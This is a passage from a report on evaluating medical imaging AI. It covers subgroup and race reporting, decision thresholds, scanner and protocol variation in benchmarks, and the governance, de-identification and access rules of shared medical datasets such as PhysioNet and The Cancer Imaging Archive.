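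The other 11 are for people who use datasets to build or test a system. Before testing, they should consult published evidence, clinical experts and people with experience of the condition to decide which groups may be at risk of worse results. They should show that the data suit the population the system is intended for, report results with confidence intervals for each chosen group, and then look for problems in groups they had not identified beforehand. If results differ between groups, they should state the clinical risk and how they plan to reduce it.

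Alderman and colleagues ask for a written reflection on each item in the list instead of a yes or no, because every dataset has limits and a checklist rewards people for hiding them. They want teams that can't meet an item to say so and explain why, and readers to count the admission in the dataset's favour. They expect that some items will be impractical early in development, and that small teams will need funding to do the work.

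This approach makes it easier to be open about a dataset's gaps, which is probably the right place to start given how little most datasets disclose. But the recommendations set no minimum number of patients for any group. A dataset with no dark-skinned patients could follow all 18 documentation items as long as their absence was clearly reported. A regulator or hospital that wants enough patients in each group has to set its own minimum, and the arithmetic above is one way to do it.

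### BenchX and its smallest groups

Chen and colleagues built BenchX to score models by patient group and type of scan as well as on average. It has 85,355 abdominal CT scans from six collections, four of them gathered by the team and two already public. They tested 12 models for detecting pancreatic tumours, all trained on another public dataset. To fill in missing details, they had language models read the radiology reports and extract each patient's age, sex and race. Two language models agreed on about 98% of scans, and a radiologist reviewed the rest. Race is still unknown for 64.5% of scans according to the percentage in the paper, or about 75% according to its count.

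The paper concludes that models fail badly for the young and for Black and Pacific Islander patients, with sensitivity near zero for most of the leading models. The evidence is much weaker than 85,355 scans would suggest. The main results by race come from Merlin, a collection of 25,393 scans from Stanford. Every model's sensitivity was either 0% or 50% for Black patients and either 0% or 100% for Pacific Islanders. Together with the other published rates, these figures imply that the comparison covered only about 700 scans, and that the scans with a tumour included two from Black patients, one from a Pacific Islander, 48 from White patients and 11 from Asian patients. If a model misses both of two tumours, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 0% to 66%.

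In another BenchX collection, from the eastern United States, the best model overall, MedNeXt, by contrast found tumours at a higher rate in Black patients than in White patients. The rates imply 20 scans with a tumour from Black patients, of which MedNeXt found 11 (55%), compared with 54 of 126 (43%) from White patients. Even 20 scans are too few to prove that a model works equally well for both groups, but these results don't support the claim that models consistently fail Black patients.

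The results by age have a different problem. Chen and colleagues rely mainly on the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + missed cases)

Like positive predictive value, F1 rises when more of the test patients have the disease. In the eastern US collection, the published rates imply that 2 of 24 scans from patients aged 20 or under showed a tumour, compared with 162 of 164 from patients over 80. A program that flagged every scan would have an F1 of 15% in the youngest group and 99% in the oldest. The models do seem to find tumours more easily in older patients. The sensitivity of U-Net, a standard network, was 62.5% for patients aged 21 to 40 and 86.4% for those over 80, but its F1 rose from 41% to 93%, which greatly exaggerates the gap. Differences between the sexes were small for most models.

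Chen and colleagues also trained MedNeXt on synthetic tumours, generated to match patients' age, sex and type of scan. Average sensitivity in the eastern US collection rose from 53.5% to 85.5%, with gains in every group. F1 still fell by 4 to 5 points for Asian and Black patients, so the model must have raised more false alarms. Synthetic cases may be useful for training, but a test set needs real patients, because a generator trained on few members of a group can't show how that group's tumours look.

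A benchmark that reports results by group should give the number of patients with and without the disease next to each score. In BenchX, these counts would have been enough to caution readers against the most alarming claims.

### The same ranking at a different threshold

A model may make more errors in one group because it is worse at telling sick from healthy people in that group. This lowers the group's AUC, and the remedy is a better model. But a model can also rank patients equally well within two groups and still give lower scores to both the sick and the healthy people in one of them. A shared threshold then produces different error rates in the two groups.

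Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy people and on 2 for sick people. In a minority group, all scores are half a point lower. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups, but with a threshold of 1, the model catches 84% of sick people in the majority and 69% in the minority, and raises false alarms for 16% and 7% of healthy people respectively. Lowering the minority's threshold to 0.5 would give both groups the same error rates without retraining.

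Lotfinia and colleagues tested which of these explanations fits existing models. They used 702,206 images from ten public datasets, covering chest X-rays and images of the skin and the back of the eye. Each of their 133 models combined a pretrained network, which turns an image into a list of numbers, with a simple classifier for one finding. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of cases in the tuning data. For the 117 chest X-ray models, they compared racial groups within each of the two hospitals that record race.

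None of the 117 models showed a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. False alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR and in 54 at Stanford, which supplied CheXpert. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy images in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Fewer false alarms often came with more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the models raised a median of 13 false alarms per 100 healthy images for Hispanic patients and 28 for White patients, but caught 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients.

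AUC differed significantly between men and women in only one of five datasets, mostly for enlarged hearts, though false alarm rates differed in four. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models had significantly different AUCs across age bands, so the differences between older and younger patients come partly from how well the models rank patients. Most of the differences between insurance groups disappeared when the team compared patients of similar age. Patients on Medicare, the US programme mainly for people over 65, are much older than the rest, so benchmarks without patients' ages would have made insurance look like the cause.

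The racial gaps persisted when the team trained 22 networks in other ways, including on racially balanced data and on reports stripped of demographic words. The median gap in false alarms was about 10 per 100 after balanced training and 9 per 100 in a network with random settings that had learned nothing from images. This casts doubt on the common view that balanced training data will remove such gaps.

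The evidence that the threshold matters is strong, but the evidence that the models rank every race equally well is weaker. At the Boston hospital, the median racial gap in AUC was 0.060, and a gap had to reach about 0.082 to be statistically significant, so a real difference of 0.05 could easily have gone undetected. There are many more images without a given finding than with it, so the study had a better chance of detecting differences in false alarms. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result doesn't prove equality.

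The study also strengthens the case for reporting each hospital's results separately. When the team pooled patients across hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant racial difference in AUC, compared with none at either hospital alone. Three quarters of the Black patients came from Boston and three quarters of the Asian patients from Stanford, so some of the apparent racial difference was a difference between hospitals.

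Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers and hospitals check the threshold for each group before retraining a model. They didn't test whether separate thresholds would work, or whether correcting one group's errors would harm another. Separate thresholds are contentious, and STANDING Together asks developers to document them but doesn't recommend them because it considers the research on such methods unsettled. A hospital that set thresholds by race would have to record every patient's race reliably and justify treating two people with the same score differently. It could avoid some of this by setting the threshold using its own patients' data, or separately for each type of X-ray, before considering race.

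### Race labels and the cost of richer metadata

All of these comparisons depend on labels that many researchers distrust. Race categories differ between countries, and in some places tribe or caste affects health more. In BenchX, the US collections use categories such as Asian, Black and White, while one of the European collections uses African, Arab, Balkan, Georgian, Russian and Turkish, so scores for "White" patients can't be compared across the two. Hospital records aren't consistent either. For the Boston data, Lotfinia and colleagues had to use the race that staff had recorded most often across a patient's admissions. Alderman and colleagues want patients to describe themselves wherever possible.

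Race often stands in for other factors that affect health. Sickle cell disease has a genetic cause that is more common in people with ancestry in sub-Saharan Africa, but in many other diseases the link with race comes from poverty, discrimination or poor access to care. A model that uses race to predict illness may treat the effects of bad care as biological. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, give readings that are too high in people with darker skin, so skin tone would be a more precise and useful label than race in a benchmark for software that uses those readings.

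Leaving race out of the data doesn't make a model fair, because models can infer race from medical images, and other data, such as insurance status, can act as a substitute. Without race labels, evaluators also can't check whether a model works equally well for different racial groups. The best compromise is probably to keep race out of the model's inputs unless there is a good reason to include it, but to keep it in the benchmark for checking results, alongside more direct measures such as skin tone or income where these exist.

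Each detail added to a dataset makes patients easier to identify, especially those in the small groups where performance most needs checking. A patient's age, ethnicity, hospital and rare diagnosis may be enough to pick out their record, and linking two datasets makes this easier still. In some countries, a record of a person's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. Alderman and colleagues advise dataset makers to assess the risk of identification and, where it is high, to publish only totals for each group.

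Publishing only group totals protects patients, but it prevents outsiders from computing a model's sensitivity for a group, because they would need to know which group each test case belongs to. With a sequestered test set, the evaluating body can keep those details private and publish only the scores. Scores for very small groups can still reveal information. From the published rates for Merlin, readers can work out that exactly one of the Pacific Islander scans in the comparison showed a pancreatic tumour. An evaluating body should therefore withhold results for groups below a minimum size, which would also have kept a sensitivity based on one tumour out of the table.

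## Does the benchmark cover the scanners and imaging protocols in use?

A benchmark with the right mix of patients can still give a hospital misleading results if the images come from scanners unlike the hospital's own. Hospitals buy scanners from different manufacturers and keep them for years, and their staff choose the settings, known as the imaging protocol, for each type of scan.

### Why two machines give different images of the same body

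A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body from many angles, and software calculates a cross-section from the measurements. At a lower radiation dose, fewer X-rays reach the detector and the image is grainier. Graininess is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the dose, so a scan at 1 milligray (mGy) is about √14 ≈ 3.7 times as grainy as one at 14 mGy. Each slice averages the tissue across its depth, so a 5 mm slice is less grainy than a 1 mm slice, but a 2 mm nodule may be hard to distinguish from the lung around it.

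The reconstruction software also affects the image. Filtered back-projection, an older method, leaves much of the grain in place, while iterative reconstruction repeatedly corrects an estimate of the image and smooths the grain out. Some newer scanners use a neural network for this step. Each manufacturer has its own software, so images of the same body can differ in texture from one machine to another.

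In MRI, magnet strength (usually 1.5 or 3 tesla) changes both the signal and the contrast between tissues. CT values are measured in Hounsfield units, a fixed scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Ordinary MRI values have no such scale, so the same value can represent muscle on one machine and blood on another.

In pathology, laboratories stain thin slices of tissue with dyes before scanning them, and the shade varies between laboratories and over time. The scanner's lamp, sensor, colour calibration and lens also affect how the image looks. In *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images*, Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues (2022) show images of breast cancer tissue from two scanners by the same company, Hamamatsu, with different colours and depth of field.

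Doctors usually adapt to such differences without effort. A radiologist looking for a nodule searches for a round shape and ignores the grain. A neural network has only the pixel values, so if every training image has similar grain, it cannot learn that grain is irrelevant. Its scores may shift on a new scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different devices. The AUC stayed about the same, but calibration, the match between a model's scores and the true frequency of disease, shifted with the scanner. With one fixed threshold, error rates could then differ between scanners even where the AUC did not, as Lotfinia and colleagues found between racial groups.

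### Leaving one scanner out

Developers often split a dataset at random, so images from every scanner end up in both the training set and the test set. This estimates how well a model works on scanners whose images it was trained on. Leave-one-scanner-out testing estimates how well it would work at a hospital with a different scanner. Developers train the model on images from all scanners but one, test it on images from the remaining scanner, repeat this for each scanner in turn, and average the results.

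*A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (Amirian, Bach and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods using a phantom, an artificial body made for scanning. The phantom is made of paper printed with iodine ink, which absorbs X-rays, and copies a real patient's CT scan. The team marked six regions in its liver: two cysts, a metastasis, a haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) and two areas of normal tissue. They averaged the protocol settings from a survey of 21 Swiss scanners, then used those settings to scan the phantom on 13 scanners from four manufacturers at eight institutions. They used five doses and repeated nearly every setting ten times, producing 649 scans.

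Two image series from the same scanner typically differed by 7 to 11 Hounsfield units, and series from different scanners by 24 to 85, though imperfect alignment accounts for some of this. Two scanners of the same Siemens model at different hospitals differed by 39. When the team converted images of a single cyst into lists of numbers and plotted them, the points clustered by manufacturer and scanner. These clusters must come from the equipment because there was only one "patient", whereas the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals could have used differences between patients.

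The team then trained classifiers to tell the four tissue types apart at 10 mGy. The table shows the average accuracy on a scanner that the training data didn't include.

| Method for describing the image | Trained on 1 scanner | Trained on the 12 other scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed measurements (radiomics) | 92.0% | 98.6% |
| Small neural network | 94.9% | 99.8% |
| SwinUNETR, a larger network | 81.9% | 98.5% |

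SwinUNETR's accuracy was 99.8% with a random split, which put images from all 13 scanners in the training data. The drop to 98.5% means about seven times as many errors (1.5% against 0.2%). Training on one scanner instead of 12 reduced accuracy much more, but it also meant far fewer training images.

Even leaving one scanner out was an easy test. Each manufacturer supplied at least two of the 13 scanners, so the 12 training scanners always included one from the same company as the test scanner. The dataset also included two Siemens models twice. Leaving out a whole manufacturer would be harder, and Amirian and colleagues warn that similarity between one company's scanners can bias the results. The training and test sets also contained the same six pieces of liver, and the team acknowledges that the task was simple. The experiment is good evidence that the scanner affects a model, but it can't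 show how large the effect would be in patients.

*Impact of CT dose on AI performance* (Martín Asiain, Amirian and colleagues, 2026) used the same phantom to train classifiers at one dose and test them at the others. Radiomics and SwinUNETR lost accuracy, especially when trained at 14 mGy and tested at 1 mGy. The small network and CT-FM, a large model pretrained on 148,000 CT scans, stayed close to perfect. Martín Asiain and colleagues think CT-FM's large and varied pretraining data probably made it robust. But the small network had been pretrained on only 60 scans, so a large pretraining set can't be necessary, at least for a task this easy. Neither a model's size nor the amount of pretraining data reliably predicted robustness in the experiment with identical slides. A buyer can't infer robustness from a product's description and needs results for each dose and scanner.

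### Heart scans from four manufacturers

M&Ms was a 2020 competition to write software that outlines the heart's two main chambers and its muscle on MRI. *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation* (Campello, Gkontra and colleagues, 2021) describes its 375 scans, which came from six hospitals in Spain, Germany and Canada. Teams trained on 75 labelled scans from Siemens machines, 75 from Philips machines and 25 unlabelled scans from General Electric (GE) machines. They had no training scans from Canon machines. The test set had 40 scans from each of the four manufacturers.

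The main measure was the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the areas inside the two outlines. A perfect match scores 1. The organisers' simplest baseline, a standard network, averaged 0.870 on Siemens and Philips scans and 0.818 on GE scans, a drop of 6.0%. The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, averaged 0.891 and 0.876, a drop of 1.7%.

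The top three teams relied heavily on data augmentation. During training, they randomly changed the brightness, contrast, blur and noise of the images so that the network couldn't depend on the look of one scanner's images. All three beat a version of the same software with fewer such changes. Other teams got similar results by training a network to outline the heart while penalising it for keeping information about the scanner's manufacturer.

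The baseline lost only 1.3% on Canon scans, despite never having trained on any, and the winner lost 1.6%. The winner scored higher on Canon scans (0.876 against 0.859), but its gap between familiar and unfamiliar machines was no smaller. The last-placed team lost 51%. Its only augmentation was generating images that imitated other manufacturers' scans, which can't be done for a machine without images from it.

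*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* describes later use of the winning software on a much larger set of scans, from 29,908 people in a national health study.

### Tumour slides from six scanners

In the 2021 MIDOG challenge, teams had to find mitotic figures, the dividing cells that pathologists count to judge how fast a tumour is growing. Aubreville and colleagues took all 300 breast cancer cases from one hospital in Utrecht and assigned them to scanners at random, so the patients and staining should have differed between scanners only by chance.

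The training set had 50 cases from each of four scanners, with no labels for the cases from one scanner. The final test had 20 cases from each of four scanners, including two scanners that were new to the teams. The table gives F1 scores for the organisers' baseline, which used only standard augmentation, and for the winner.

| Test scanner | In the training data? | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
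| A (Hamamatsu XR) | Yes, with labels | 0.687 | 0.793 |
| D (Leica GT 450) | Yes, without labels | 0.700 | 0.728 |
| E (3DHISTECH) | No | 0.657 | 0.781 |
| F (Hamamatsu 2.0RS) | No | 0.606 | 0.634 |

The winner separated each image into fine detail, which carries the structure of the cells, and coarse variation, which carries most of the colour. It then swapped the coarse part between images to create new training examples. Its score on scanner E was almost as high as on scanner A, but on scanner F it was 0.159 lower. Hamamatsu made scanner F and two of the four training scanners, while 3DHISTECH, which made scanner E, made none of the training scanners. A manufacturer's name is therefore a poor guide to how unfamiliar its images will be to an AI model, so a benchmark should record the exact scanner model.

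These scores are imprecise because each scanner has 20 cases. The winner's confidence interval on scanner F runs from 0.583 to 0.732. Aubreville and colleagues also suggest that scanner F's images may be harder for anyone to read, or that the experts who labelled them were less used to how they look. If so, some of the drop reflects errors in the reference standard.

Other differences can matter more than the scanner. The 2022 challenge added several tumour types and animal tissue, and *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023) reports that the gap between tumour types seems larger than that between scanners. The 2021 test used only small areas chosen by a pathologist, but hospital software may have to search the whole slide. According to *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (2026), the 2025 challenge added randomly chosen areas and areas full of lookalike cells.

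### Separating the machine from the hospital

In M&Ms, all the GE scans came from one hospital in Barcelona, where 19 of the 75 people had heart disease caused by high blood pressure, compared with 6 of the other 300. The baseline model's poor result on GE scans could therefore be due to the scanner, the patients or the clinicians who drew the first outlines. Altering the look of the training images seems to have helped, so the scanner was probably part of the cause. Scores were also lower on Siemens scans from Montreal than on those from the Barcelona hospital that supplied all the Siemens training data. The Montreal scanner's magnet was twice as strong, but more than half of the patients there also had conditions outside the challenge's main categories.

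Hospital, device and patient mix are usually entangled in this way because each hospital scans its own patients on its own machines. In an invented example, a cancer centre with scanner X treats advanced tumours, and a screening clinic with scanner Y finds early ones. A model's sensitivity is 90% at the centre and 78% at the clinic. A benchmark with only those two groups can't explain the 12-point gap. In a crossed design, both kinds of patient are scanned on both machines:

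| | Scanner X | Scanner Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre patients | 90% | 88% |
| Screening clinic patients | 80% | 78% |

Only 2 points of the gap come from the scanner and 10 come from the patients, so the hospital would waste money by buying a new scanner to close it.

Crossed designs are easy in pathology, because scanning a slide again does no harm. *SCORPION* (2025) is a dataset of 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners, so any change in a model's output between scans of a sample comes from the device. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that the scanner affects even large, general-purpose pathology models, and reduced the effect with an extra training objective. MIDOG's organisers had also scanned every slide on scanner A. Scoring the models on both scans of each test slide would have shown directly how much of the drop on scanner F came from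 the device.

Repeat CT scans expose patients to more radiation, so researchers may instead reconstruct one scan in several ways or add noise to imitate a lower dose. Martín Asiain and colleagues describe a study that tested a lung nodule model on scans with added noise. The share of nodules the model rated high-risk fell from 58% at full dose to 52% at a simulated 5% of the dose. Another study used a scanner with two X-ray tubes to produce seven dose levels from one examination. Only 11% of the radiomic measurements were consistent across all settings, and slice thickness had the most influence. A benchmark that records the scanner but not the slice thickness could therefore miss an important cause of errors.

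Phantoms avoid the radiation problem but don't represent patients well. The paper phantom can't imitate anything less dense than paper, such as the air in the lungs, so it wouldn't suit software for chest scans. Its results also may not carry over to real bodies. SwinUNETR classified the phantom's tissue almost perfectly, but it came last of four methods at identifying organs in 140 real CT scans, with 81.8% accuracy against 96.5% for CT-FM. The best benchmark would probably score software on a large test set of ordinary patient scans and use a smaller set of phantoms and repeat scans to explain the differences between machines.

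### Old scanners and new ones

Benchmark makers should start by surveying which devices hospitals in the target population use, as Amirian and colleagues did for protocols. Covering every model is too expensive. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points takes about 138 patients with the disease, so 13 scanners would need about 1,800. They will have to group devices by features likely to affect the image, such as detector type, magnet strength and slice thickness, and check with repeat scans that the machines within a group give similar results.

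The FDA advises developers to retire test data from outdated equipment, but age alone is a poor reason to do so, because a hospital that still uses a 15-year-old scanner needs to know whether the software works on it. It makes more sense to remove a device from the main score when few hospitals in the target population use it, and to report its results separately until none do. Any such change creates a new version of the benchmark, so developers need to have older models scored again.

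No patient scans are available from a scanner that is not yet on the market, but its manufacturer can scan phantoms on the new machine and on older ones and compare a model's answers. This is relatively cheap. *Data from CT Phantom Scans for Head, Chest, and Controlled Protocols* (Ger, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) provides phantom scans from 100 scanners. *Dual-energy CT and photon-counting CT images of anthropomorphic phantoms* (2026) covers a newer technology, photon-counting CT, in which the detector counts individual X-rays and measures their energy instead of adding them up.

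Leave-one-scanner-out results also give a rough forecast of performance on a new scanner, and the worst result is safer to plan around than the average. The forecast holds only if the new scanner resembles the old ones, and one with a new type of detector may not. A stricter test would be to train on older scanners and measure how much performance drops on the newest generation. Once the new scanner is on sale, the benchmark's owner can collect cases from the first hospitals to install it and report results on them separately until there are enough cases for a reliable score.

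## Who governs a shared dataset, and who may use it?

Someone has to choose the patients and scanners for a benchmark and decide when to replace old cases. In medical research, such decisions have usually fallen to whoever had the most power, including funders and investigators, according to *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* (Clayton, Rose and colleagues, 2025). A governing body makes these decisions under published rules that can outlast the original team.

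NORC's *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026) offers a template for governing a shared dataset. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, wrote the report for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), but it isn't an official HHS position. The report groups the decisions into governance structure, data access, technical infrastructure, law and ethics, and sustainability. A governance committee sets policy and may review requests for the most sensitive data. Data stewards check that datasets meet the standards and that users follow the rules, data custodians run the computers and security, and support staff help users. *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026) condenses this into a framework with patients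 on the committee, a yearly audit and a route of appeal for people refused access. The recommendations come from a review of 34 sources, so they reflect what other projects have written down, and nobody has tested which of the rules work.

Both documents concern training data from health records, and neither has a rule for test data that developers must not see. The closest rule bans using the datasets for clinical or regulatory decisions unless the resulting models have passed rigorous, independent validation. The roles would suit a benchmark well enough, but the access rules would not, because they sort data by privacy risk. A scan of a phantom identifies nobody and would go in the open tier, but publishing it would spoil it as a test case. A benchmark needs another category for cases that only the evaluating body may see, such as the one-fifth of its data that MIDRC sequesters.

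### What to collect

Training data and test data require different decisions at the start about what to collect. Bridge2AI, an NIH programme, has funded four datasets that other researchers will use for purposes nobody can yet predict. One of them, the diabetes dataset AI-READI, therefore includes many kinds of data, such as surveys, eye images, glucose readings and environmental measurements. A benchmark's committee can be more selective, because the intended use determines which cases and details the benchmark needs.

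Public archives depend on what researchers offer. The Cancer Imaging Archive, run by the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), takes proposals for new collections, and an NCI advisory group reviews them (The Cancer Imaging Archive, 2026). In December 2025, the archive appealed for scans of healthy people (The Cancer Imaging Archive, 2025). Testers need such scans to measure how often a cancer detector raises false alarms.

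### De-identification and consent in the United States

US hospitals can often share patient data for research without the patients' consent if they first remove identifying information. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, allows two methods, which HHS describes in *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, such as names and exact dates. Under Expert Determination, a person with statistical expertise concludes that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, and documents why. Safe Harbor is easier to check, but Expert Determination may let a benchmark keep the details needed to report results by subgroup.

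The Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human participants, exempts much research on existing records. Two of the Bridge2AI projects recruited people directly and asked for their consent. The other two did not need consent, because one uses de-identified hospital records from 14 health centres and the other uses cell lines that scientists collected decades ago.

De-identification always leaves some risk. In the check of MIMIC-CXR reports described earlier, the software missed 8 identifying words in 2,238 reports. If that sample was typical, roughly 800 such words would remain in the full set of more than 220,000 reports. Most would probably be harmless alone, but a user could come across a patient's name.

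Asking everyone for consent would give patients more control but could make the data less representative, because some groups agree less often than others. Suppose 80% of the majority agree to take part but only 40% of a minority that makes up 3% of patients. The minority's share of the dataset falls to about 1.5%. In the earlier calculation, measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 3 percentage points in that group took 256,000 randomly chosen people. At these consent rates, the hospitals would have to ask 640,000 people. Oversampling would cut that number, but it can't correct for differences between the people who agree and those who refuse. Clayton and colleagues also cite researchers who doubt that consent does much to protect privacy.

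Head scans are harder to de-identify than chest X-rays because software can reconstruct a face from a CT or MRI scan. For this reason, The Cancer Imaging Archive moved its collections of brain, head and neck cancers to a restricted licence on 6 January 2022, according to its *Data Usage Policy*. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a much wider rule for the research it funds. It would require controlled access for personal health data, individual clinical trial data and images of the face or head, among other types. Researchers could share these data openly only if participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a federal law or international agreement allowed it. Requiring only registration on a website would not count as controlled access. Comments closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH (2026) has published them.

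Under this draft, most new collections of hospital images would probably need controlled access, because hospitals usually gather such images without individual consent. Data shared before the policy takes effect could stay open after a risk assessment, so the rule might also prolong the use of ageing datasets such as the NIH chest X-rays.

### What will change in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, anyone using health data needs a specific legal ground, such as the patient's explicit consent or research under safeguards in EU or national law. The regulation usually still applies when names are replaced with codes, if somebody can link the codes to patients. The safeguards differ between countries, and even hospitals in one region may have asked patients for different kinds of consent. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* cites NAVIGATOR,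 an Italian regional collection of cancer images, as a project that had to deal with this.

The European Health Data Space regulation, which came into force on 26 March 2025, will create a common procedure for reusing health data. A researcher or company will apply to a national health data access body for a permit, and the hospitals or other holders will have to supply the data. The applicant will analyse the data in a secure computing environment and take out only results that contain no personal data. The permitted purposes include testing algorithms for medical devices. Patients will be able to opt out, so hospitals won't need to ask each of them for consent.

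The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. The reuse provisions apply to most kinds of data, including electronic health records, from March 2029, and to a few others, such as genetic data, from March 2031. Ringholm's *Entry into force and application* describes a separate obligation, also from March 2031, to exchange medical images between countries for patient care.

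The new procedure should make it easier to test a model on patients from several EU countries, but it won't produce datasets that anyone can download. It is also unclear how well project-specific permits will suit a benchmark that many developers use for years. A fixed collection would need a long-term host with its own permission to keep the data, and the host would have to decide what to do when patients already in the test set opt out.

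### Who may download the data

NORC recommends two tiers of access. Anyone may download data in the open tier, which makes it easy to repeat other people's work but impossible to track who is using the data. The controlled tier is for data that remain sensitive after de-identification, such as records of rare diseases. Users apply to the repository and, if approved, sign a data use agreement that states their purpose, forbids them to pass the data on, requires them to report breaches and sets a date for deleting the data. Controlled access takes more staff, and small institutions may struggle to meet the conditions.

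The agreement protects patients only if somebody enforces it. Clayton and colleagues point out that repositories often lack the staff and legal tools to do so, and they doubt that temporarily suspending a user's access is much of a deterrent. Neither HIPAA nor the Common Rule gives patients a right to sue over a breach. Repositories can get around the enforcement problem by not handing over the data. The Bridge2AI project with the hospital records, for example, makes researchers work inside its own cloud system. Even then, a model taken out of the system may reveal whether a particular patient's record was in its training data.

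Access also depends on the user's location. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela have had no access to NIH's controlled repositories since 4 April 2025. A Chinese model can be tested on a benchmark stored there only if an eligible researcher can run it.

**PhysioNet** hosts MIMIC-CXR and limits it to credentialed users. To get access, users must take the training course described earlier and sign an agreement for each dataset, and students must also name their supervisor as a reference. Approval may take several business days, according to Georgia Tech's instructions for a May 2026 hackathon. Under the agreement, users promise not to try to identify any patient or hospital, and to report anything they find that could identify one. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019)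 explains that users of a second edition of the X-rays must also publish their code with any paper. This helps other researchers check published scores.

**The Cancer Imaging Archive** follows the public model. By 2026 it had published 287 datasets, and more than 3,400 publications had used its data, according to NCI's *Powering Cancer Research*. According to an older edition of the archive's *Data Usage Policy*, most collections require no account and allow commercial use if users credit the source. The archive's staff de-identify and curate the images before release.

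A public archive still has to follow its funder's rules. By December 2025, The Cancer Imaging Archive no longer hosted controlled-access data itself, and the images in one head and neck cancer collection were temporarily unavailable because of new NIH policies. NCI's *General Commons Detailed Update* lists 35 of the archive's collections, many of them head, neck or brain images, in another NCI repository. In May 2026, The Cancer Imaging Archive (2026) announced a new infrastructure to comply with the policies. While the images were unavailable, new users could not have tested a model on any benchmark that relied on them.

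**Community platforms** such as Kaggle and Hugging Face, which host datasets and models, let users upload almost anything. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona et al., 2024) examined 30 heavily cited datasets: ten medical, ten of ordinary images and ten of text. Fewer than half of the medical datasets came with a licence. A popular website listed one set of eye images under an open licence, but the dataset's creators told the researchers that they had never specified a licence.

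One of the study's examples is ISIC, a series of skin lesion datasets from public competitions. The originals take up 38 gigabytes, but in May 2024 Kaggle had 640 ISIC-related datasets totalling 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much. Some added useful annotations or cropped the images, but several with about 13,000 downloads gave no source or licence. A Kaggle dataset called "ACDC lung" contained heart scans, apparently because two collections share the abbreviation ACDC.

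Copies often keep only the images and disease labels, without patient numbers, so users can't tell whether the same patient appears in both their training and test sets. Only six of the ten original medical datasets had a clear patient number for each case. Hugging Face had a version of MIMIC-CXR with no documentation at all. If it contained the images, whoever uploaded it broke PhysioNet's agreement, and later users may not have known about it.

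Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues counted datasets but didn't interview the platforms or their users, so their figures are better evidence of clutter than of harm. The platforms allow stricter access conditions than most uploaders set. For example, one chest X-ray benchmark on Hugging Face requires users to prove they have completed the training that PhysioNet requires. But each uploader decides whether to set such conditions, and Kaggle can give full marks for documentation to a dataset whose owner says it will never be updated. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that platforms appoint administrators to check licences and patient details, and stewards to monitor datasets afterwards, ideally in permanent, paid posts.

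| | PhysioNet | The Cancer Imaging Archive | Kaggle and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can download | Trained researchers who sign an agreement | Anyone, for most collections | Usually anyone |
| Who checks new datasets | Editors, who can send back incomplete submissions | An advisory group and curators | Often nobody |
| Use by companies | Scientific research only | Allowed for most collections | Depends on the uploader, who may not state a licence |
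| Main weakness | Hard to enforce the agreement after download | No record of who uses open data, or why | Copies without a source, licence or patient numbers |

PhysioNet's model is probably the best of the three for development data that carry some privacy risk, because PhysioNet keeps the documentation with the data and tells users what they have promised. The archive's model suits low-risk data better, since each extra step discourages some users. None of the three can protect a hidden test set, because users normally receive the answers along with the images.

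### Companies and their products

A ban on commercial use makes more sense for training data than for a benchmark. Patients may reasonably object to a company profiting from their scans, and people generally trust their own doctors and hospitals with their data more than they trust companies. But hospitals buy AI systems from companies, so a benchmark that excludes commercial users can't help them much in choosing a product. A company may also be unsure whether testing software it sells counts as scientific research under PhysioNet's terms.

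US public funders tend to favour open data. NIH's data-sharing policies treat academic and commercial investigators alike, and grantees need approval to restrict data to non-profit users. NCI's *Imaging Data Commons* releases more than 95% of its data under a licence that allows commercial use.

A committee might prefer to let companies test on its data but not train on them. It can write that rule into an agreement, but the rule is almost impossible to enforce once a company has a copy. Clayton and colleagues note that the way companies have used data to build large language models has already raised doubts about how far licences can restrict anyone. The rule becomes practical only if the company sends its software to be tested where the data are held.

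### Owners, hospitals and patients

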